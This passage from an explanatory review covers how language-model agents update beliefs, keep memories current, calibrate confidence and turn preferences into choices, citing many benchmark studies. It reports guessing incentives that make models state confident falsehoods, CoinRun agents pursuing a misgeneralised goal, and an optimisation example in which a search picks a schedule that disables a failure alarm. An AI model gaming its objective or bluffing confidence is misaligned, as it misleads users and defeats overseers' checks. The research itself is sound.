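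The notes may have made the task unusually hard, because they included an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow", which a model could misread as referring to the present. The scenarios were also artificial and all in Chinese. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made none of these errors under the same conditions, while its predecessor made 20, so this weakness may disappear quickly, as Sutton's side would expect.

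Correcting one error sometimes exposed another. With the added line, 102 of 189 answers used words associated with the event having happened, though the user might have missed the event. That count includes hedged wording, so the number of unsupported claims is lower.

### News that does not mention the old belief

A conversation can contain evidence that a belief is out of date without mentioning that belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he cycles to work and, months later, says he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should infer it.

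Their benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in long conversation histories. Each case comes with three requests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, the second is worded as if it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and the third is an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that depends on the new situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the models they tested, at 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

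| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about the same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| News about a related fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |

When asked whether the old fact had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly, but it accepted the old fact when the user assumed it was still true. *Time Present and Time Past* found the same weakness, with no model scoring above 27.6% on questions that contained a false premise.

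However, the middle column probably overstates the fault. A user who says he cycles every day is giving newer evidence than the report of his broken leg, and he may have recovered. Some of the news is also weaker evidence than the marking implies. In another example, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in his boot. The answer marked correct is that he has moved, but he could be on holiday. A careful reasoner would become less sure that he lives in Portland and might ask.

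Chao and colleagues also tested memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. The best existing system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but its answer was wrong in 56% of those cases. The errors began when LightMem stored the new evidence. It often found the old memory, but it marked only 3.3% of the old memories it found as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store with equal status.

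Their prototype, CUPMEM, decides as soon as news arrives which older memories to keep, replace or mark as stale. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On average, the score rose most on requests that took the old fact for granted, and almost as much on direct questions. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32% when the news was about the same fact and 43% when it was about a related one, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

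### How far to move

A system that notices new evidence still has to revise its belief by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a measure for this, the Bayesian coherence coefficient. It compares two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, before and after the model reads a piece of evidence x:

expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

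observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

In one example, the two hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer social observers. Suppose the model assigns this remark four times the probability for an Austen reader as for a Shakespeare reader. Its odds on Austen should then quadruple. The researchers take all these probabilities from the likelihood the model gives to the words. The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, over 6,460 comparisons.

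Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. The consistency score rose from 0.477 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Across all the models, the score had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are large enough. A model whose updates were always a tenth of the proper size would still have a perfect correlation. So Imran and colleagues also measured the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model, and ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 among the models whose figures they list. With slopes like these, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 2 or 3.

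It is unclear why the models update too little. The slope was lower when the model assigned a low probability to the wording of the evidence, so odd phrasing may contribute. Errors in measuring the expected updates would also flatten the slope. The coefficient uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures consistency rather than truth, and a model with false beliefs about Austen's readers could still score well. The tests covered only small models without the later training that today's assistants receive.

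Other experiments have found models updating too much rather than too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied reasoning models that chose which experiments to run next. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next revision, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. An agent whose high estimates reliably come down again has therefore over-reacted. By this test, the models drew too much from new data, both in the beliefs they stated and in the experiments they chose. The size of the error can also change over time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early in a series of games and too little later. Under-updating is therefore not a general trait of language models, and an engineer cannot correct for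 it by amplifying every update.

### How much evidence a belief rests on

How much new evidence should change a belief depends on how much evidence already supports it. If every possible bias of a coin is considered equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss, after k heads in n tosses, is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is 50% after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. If 16 more tosses give 12 heads, the estimate rises to 14/20 = 70% in the first case and to 33/58 ≈ 57% in the second.

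Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure the weight, they gave models old evidence with various shares of heads, added m new tosses and recorded the new estimates. If a is the effect of the old share on the estimate and S is the effect of the new share, then

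weight = m × a / S

For example, if the old share has four times as much effect as the share in 16 new tosses, the old evidence has a weight of 64 tosses. For an ideal reasoner, this weight equals the number of old tosses.

Nine open models received the results of 64 old coin tosses, sometimes as a toss-by-toss record and sometimes as a count of heads and tails. The evidence is identical, so the models should have given it the weight of 64 tosses both times. Instead, depending on the model, the record got the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the count got the weight of 9 to 151. The weight also changed with the wording of the question. The models ranged from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better.

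These differences matter for agents that condense old conversations to save space. Suppose the summary reports 32 heads in 64 tosses, and 16 new tosses give 12 heads. The estimate should rise from 50% to about 55%. If the model treated the summary as worth only 9 tosses, the estimate would rise to about 66%, and if it treated the summary as worth 151, only to about 52%. No single correction would work for every model, since some give summaries too much weight and others too little.

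Li and colleagues think that these models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight each time from the text in their context. A further experiment on two models with 8 billion parameters supports this view. The researchers altered the models' internal activity so that they made the predictions a different record of tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses erased most of the change, but an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the altered belief lasted about as well as a natural one, so the explanation may not hold for every design.

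The other result suggests that reasoning before answering can help. When three of the open models did so, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses came as a summary or a record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, which may explain its result.

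The coin in these experiments never changes, so 64 old tosses should always count as 64. But an inspection of the standby pump becomes weaker evidence every day. An agent whose notes record only that the pump is "95% likely to be ready" cannot tell how far to trust them, because it needs to know how much evidence there was and when someone collected it.

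## Uncertainty: confidence that does not match the evidence

A note that a pump is "95% likely to be ready" can mislead even when the evidence is recent, because 95% may be the wrong number. The test for whether it is correct depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Chance, ignorance and unlisted outcomes

Some uncertainty comes from chance. If 10% of pumps with a certain warning fail within a month, and nothing measurable sets those pumps apart, then 10% is the best possible answer and more data will not improve it. Other uncertainty comes from ignorance. An agent that has not read the maintenance log may assign a 50% probability to the claim that someone replaced the bearing last year, but it could find out by reading the log. The probability of heads in a coin toss is also 50%, so we can't tell from the probability alone whether it is worth gathering more information.

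An agent may also have left out the true explanation. Suppose it is diagnosing a faulty pump and lists three causes: a worn bearing (60%), a leaking seal (30%) and a blocked inlet (10%). These add up to 100%, which gives an electrical fault a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so the agent will keep ruling out an electrical fault however much evidence of one it sees.

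Such evidence can even make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the agent detects a burning smell, which occurs with 1 in 1,000 worn bearings and with 1 in 10,000 leaking seals or blocked inlets. The probability of a worn bearing rises from 60% to 94%, because the smell is even less likely under the other two causes. If the agent had reserved 1% for an electrical fault, which produces the smell half the time, it would now give that fault 89%. The agent's original beliefs implied that the smell should occur in only about 6 cases in 10,000, which was a warning sign.

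Alan Turing devised an estimate of the probability that the next outcome will be one that has not occurred before, which is the share of past observations whose outcome has occurred exactly once. If 200 breakdown reports include 6 whose causes appear nowhere else in the records, about 3% of future breakdowns should have a new cause, provided the future resembles the past. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to predict how often language models will state plausible falsehoods. If 20% of people's birthdays in the training text are mentioned only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

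### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers group answers by confidence, measure the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. If the same system also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence and 180 are right, the gap for that group is zero. Its calibration error is then (100 × 20 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 5 points, which looks small even though the system is overconfident by 20 points on the answers it is most sure of.

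A well-calibrated system can still be inaccurate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that got every question wrong would have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. Calibrated confidence scores can also be unhelpful. A system that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

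Models trained only to predict text tend to be well calibrated. Their training penalises them for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave some kind of statement more probability than its frequency justified, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Later training has other aims. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, and *Position* (2026) describes this kind of decline as a wider problem.

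In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured how training on examples of preferred answers affected four families of small open models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed. The training had made all the models' probabilities more extreme, and rescaling each model's scores by a single number brought calibration back to roughly its earlier level.

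### When the questions change

That sort of correction works only while the questions stay similar, because calibration depends on the questions as well as the system. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to any answer that sounds familiar, and is right about 95% of common facts and 35% of obscure ones. If three-quarters of the questions concern common facts, it gets 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80% right and is perfectly calibrated. If three-quarters concern obscure facts, the same system gets only 50% right, 30 points below its stated confidence.

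Moon found that confidence estimates based on one set of questions can be too high or too low on another. He asked each of 12 small open models whether its own answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability of being right. A simple program then released only answers with a probability above 75%. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the program was overconfident on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects, and scored worse than if it had answered none of them. When the conversion was based on PopQA, the program was too cautious on TriviaQA.

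Overconfidence in unfamiliar settings was a known problem before language models became common. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of image classifier is almost always highly confident about inputs far from anything in its training. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class's score changes at a constant rate. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays in one region, so the differences between the scores keep growing. With two classes, the usual formula turns a score difference of 2 into a probability of 88%. Ten times further out, the difference is about 20 and the probability exceeds 99.9999%.

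A network's confidence about an image can be far too high, even though limits on pixel values keep it from growing forever. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to inputs far from the training data, with little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds what is in effect a "none of these" class, whose probability comes to dominate far from the training data.

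In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark to compare how well different methods of estimating uncertainty work under distribution shift. They argued that users most need good estimates when inputs differ from the training data. The mathematics for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly to language models, but language models have a similar problem on difficult questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models had a calibration error above 70% when none scored above 30%. Those figures describe models from around 2025, and today's models score much higher.

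### Probabilities that contradict each other

Probabilities should also be coherent, meaning that they agree with each other. An agent that gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation is incoherent, whether or not the claim is true. It should be willing to pay 70 for a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is true, and 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is false. If it bought both, it would spend 130 and be certain to get back only 100. Changing the probabilities to 55% and 45% makes them coherent and reduces their total squared error whether the claim is true or false.

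Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models on pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then checked rules such as

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

All four models broke these rules in much the same way people do. One explanation is that the models pulled every estimate towards the middle. Suppose the true probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50%, and each estimate is 0.8 times the true probability plus 10 points. The estimates are then 34%, 26% and 50%, and the first two minus the third comes to 10 points instead of zero. Larger models broke the rules less, but none was fully coherent. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths,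 2025) later extracted probabilities from the internal activity of open models, and these were more coherent than the ones the models stated.

Newer models do well on the best-known probability rule, that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke this rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

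However, success on familiar versions of this problem may not carry over to new ones. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. The classic version of the problem describes a person and asks whether she is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered this version correctly all 500 times, but was wrong all 500 times on an edited version with the same structure, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 such problems, it was wrong in 54% of responses.

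Random error can't explain a change from 500 right answers to 500 wrong ones. The classic version is in many textbooks, so Jev may have learned the answer without learning the rule. Or Jev may take "has the job" to mean "has the job and is not an activist", as people sometimes do. That would make some of its choices more reasonable, but it would not explain why Jev had no trouble with the classic version.

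In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation sum to 100%. For 160 texts with three possible labels each, they asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The sum of Jev's two probabilities was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model running without reasoning, the sum was off by 12.2 points when the model stated its probabilities and by 29.3 points when Li and colleagues read the probability of "yes" directly from its output. With the second method, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 cases. An agent that relied on it could reach opposite decisions depending on whether its designer asked "Is the pump safe?" or "Is the pump unsafe?"

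The best reasoning models are more coherent, even on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records and asked for the probability of an event in two ways. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reliability of one of them, the Gazette, is uncertain. A model can estimate the probability of closure directly or through the Gazette:

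P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

With the correct values, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

| Model | Average mismatch (log-odds) | Part that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
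| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Near a probability of 50%, a mismatch of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent part can be the larger number because the two columns use different kinds of average, and it is imprecise because it rests on 57 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average mismatch, but GLM's comes mostly from answers that vary with the wording. Averaging answers across several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's mismatch, while Gemini's would largely remain.

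Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the items on a list sum to one. They had trouble reasoning through something uncertain that nobody had stated. Reasoning for longer did not make them more coherent.

Answers with a mismatch above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with almost none, so a large mismatch was a useful warning. Potash also asked some questions about causes, and in one case a mismatch of 0.30 exposed a mistake. When asked what would happen if someone imposed a certain way of charging batteries, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the rate among batteries that people had chosen to charge that way. This direct answer ignored the confounder, even though the model had correctly answered every question needed for the adjustment formula.

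Some of Potash's other questions are about a faulty pump and state that exactly one of three faults is present. This isn't guaranteed with a real pump. A model could be fully coherent on these questions and still fail to allow for a fault that isn't on the list.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the false confidence in language models on how people grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the best score by never admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

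Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If p is the probability of being right and each error costs t / (1 − t) points, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points, so it should say "I don't know". This is the pump agent's threshold again, with a wrong answer costing 3 and withholding a right one costing 1.

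The penalty makes a large difference to how two OpenAI models compare on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −5 | −56 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −46 | −210 |

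By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but it makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table therefore came from declining to guess, not from having less knowledge.

This comparison shows that accuracy rankings favour models that guess, but not how much of the guessing those rankings cause. GPT-5-mini left most of the questions unanswered even though such rankings were common, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. Stating the penalty also makes the test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

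### Stated confidence, repeated answers and abstention

Models tend to be too confident when asked how sure they are. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a calibration error of 16 to 27 points for the confidence that four models stated, and 3 to 11 points for confidence calculated from the probabilities they gave to their answers. The comparison favours the calculated confidence because it had been corrected for calibration.

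Another way is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried a minimal version of this in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

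| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so it would lower a model's accuracy ranking. Of the answers GPT-5 still gave, 75% were right, up from 53%. The rest were wrong despite the agreement. Repeating a question exposes guesses, but a model that learned an outdated law will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

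Neither experiment compares stated confidence with repeated answers on the same questions, so they don't settle which is better calibrated. *Position* describes a test that could. A model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then answers it many times, and the estimate is compared with the share of correct answers. If the model states 90% but gets 14 out of 20 right, or 70%, the gap is 20 points. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not reliably fix overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated answers can help.

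Good confidence estimates are of little use if the model doesn't act on them. Without the check, all four models in the table abstained more often when the stated threshold rose, as they should. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, they still gave so many wrong answers that each would have scored higher by answering nothing. These models' successors may do better.

Moon's small open models hardly responded to the threshold. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires. The 91% abstention rate alone is therefore not evidence that the models were being careful.

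The models also had trouble applying the threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. In another test, Moon told them the probability that their answer was right and varied the threshold for answering. A model that followed the rule would give an answer with an 80% chance of being right when the threshold was 50% and withhold it when the threshold was 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

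## Utility: what is valued and how beliefs become choices

The models that ignored Moon's threshold did so even when he told them the probabilities, so better calibration would not have helped them. They failed at the later step, where beliefs and values turn into a choice. An agent can fail there in three ways. It may pursue the wrong objective, it may have preferences that contradict each other, or it may have sound beliefs and preferences but not act on them.

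### Pursuing the wrong objective

The waterworks agent that ignored the flooded basement had the wrong objective because someone entered the wrong number. A system can also learn the wrong objective from correct rewards. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. Placing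 the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

These were small networks trained on one game, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it happens in today's models. The word "goal" describes how the agents behaved, and they may have had only a habit of moving right.

Even an objective that is right on average can mislead an agent that searches for the best option. Suppose ten options are each worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the option with the highest one, which averages about 1.5. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Errors in the probabilities have the same effect as errors in the utilities.

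The table shows how the curse grows with the number of options. In the last two columns, the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Options compared | Estimate for the chosen option, if all are worth 0 | Estimate for the chosen option, if true values vary | Its true value, if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

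When true values vary this much, half the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the options, so the agent should halve each estimate. This doesn't change which of the ten options looks best, but it can change whether the agent should choose it. If the agent also has a familiar option that is certainly worth 1.5, it should choose that one, because the option estimated at 2.2 has an expected value of only about 1.1.

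Searching more options still helps in this example because the errors are of similar size for every option. It can make the result worse if a few options have enormous errors. Suppose an agent looks for the maintenance schedule with the fewest recorded failures, and one schedule in a thousand gets a perfect score because it switches off the failure alarm. The chance of finding such a schedule is 1% in a search through 10 random schedules, 63% in a search through 1,000, and 99% in a search through 5,000. The objective has the same flaw each time, but a larger search is more likely to find such a schedule and choose it. This is one reason for proposals to keep a system uncertain about its objective.

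### Fitting utilities to choices

Nobody writes down a utility for every outcome a language model might face, so researchers infer its utilities from its choices. They show the model two outcomes, ask which it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. A common method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a random variation σ, and assumes that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

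Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose the denominator is 1 for every pair, and a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. Each gap in utility is then 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model should choose A over C 98% of the time. If it usually chooses C, these utilities don't describe it. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some of the pairs and test them on the rest. The fit determines only the differences between utilities, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked outcome is good or bad.

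Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used this method and concluded that language models have coherent values, and that larger models are more coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions or nationalities, or among animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

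This is strong evidence that the models' choices among the listed outcomes follow a ranking, but that ranking may not extend to new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with seven versions of each of 100 statements from the 2025 work, ordered from least to most desirable. For example, a statement about press freedom could range from heavy censorship to strong legal protection. The models chose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

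On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition. The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better one about 97% of the time when choosing between two versions of the same statement. So a model could prefer version 5 to version 4, yet choose version 5 less often than version 4 when each was paired with the same third statement.

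| Model | Coherent sequences, reasoning off | Coherent sequences, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models. Size was a poorer guide, since GPT-5.4 scored below its smaller Mini version in both modes.

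The test is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole sequence. If dips occur independently, a score of 59.5% means only about 8% of the steps went the wrong way (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). The test is also too easy in one respect, because a model that always chose the other statement would pass every time, since its score would never fall across the seven versions. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one version to the next. With reasoning on, it showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of the sequences, the lowest share of any configuration.

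The failures also depended on the subject. With reasoning off, 68% of sequences about life and species were coherent, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are greater on subjects such as freedom and religion.

Preferences can also shift when the options stay the same and only their presentation changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, all without reasoning, to choose between investments. They gave each investment the value

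V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% with 20%. Their values are equal when β = 0.07 / 0.0419 ≈ 1.7, so a model with a higher β should choose the safer one. For open models, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of the preference directly from the scores the model gave to the answers "A" and "B".

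All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees. They ranked the investments consistently and nearly always rejected any that had both a lower return and a higher risk than another. But moving an investment within the list could change the value a model gave it, and adding a third investment worse than the other two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. These shifts alter the choice only when two options are close. They would probably not affect a pump agent comparing expected losses of 10 and 5, but if the losses were 5.1 and 5, the order of the list could decide whether the pump stops.

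### Attitudes to risk

A risk-averse agent will accept less than a gamble's average payoff to avoid the gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which they varied to find where each model switched from gambling to taking the sure amount. A risk-neutral agent gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and declines when it is 11, and its switching point is about 9.5 on their scale. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models' answers also depended less on the format of the question.

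Mikaelson and colleagues think these two changes are related. A model that calculates the expected value gets the same answer however the question is worded. Older models fit this explanation, because they were closer to risk-neutral when the format let them write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together. Cautious choices can also be stable if they follow from a clear rule. When a scenario stated that a bad result would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, models that avoided the gamble still avoided it when the wording changed.

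A model could answer one gamble consistently and still treat risk differently in others. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid one worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% at the smaller stake and 24% at the larger. A company that tests a model only with small sums could misjudge how it will handle large ones. Some models also became more cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases.

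Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the trend towards stability. Presenting the sure amounts together rather than separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens, but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

An agent may act cautiously because it sees more danger or because it tolerates less. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by recording how dangerous each agent rated a situation and how cautiously it acted at a given rating. They compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone in wind, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. The models' risk attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's.

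Five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, took the most risk with the drone and the least in the other two tasks. Leaving it out after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is. With all six models included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings. How sharply the models' caution rose with perceived danger also differed between tasks. Knowing that one model is generally more cautious than another therefore doesn't tell an operator how high the risk must be before either would stop a pump.

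### Acting against one's own beliefs

Even a good account of what a model believes and prefers may not predict what it does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examined this problem with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each chose A or B over many rounds, and the model had to infer the opponent's fixed strategy. The other two were a poker game with 20 cards and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff.

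The researchers read the models' beliefs with linear probes. Just before a model acts, its internal activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, h. A probe multiplies h by a table of weights, W, and adds constants, b. The probe then converts the result, Wh + b, into probabilities. The researchers trained each probe on games in which they knew the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and tested it on other games. They also asked the models directly what they believed.

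The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. So a model's internal activity can contain more accurate information than its stated beliefs.

A probe might do the inference itself instead of reading the model's conclusion. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the raw record of the game. This predictor did no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the model must have done some of that inference. But the predictor was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A.

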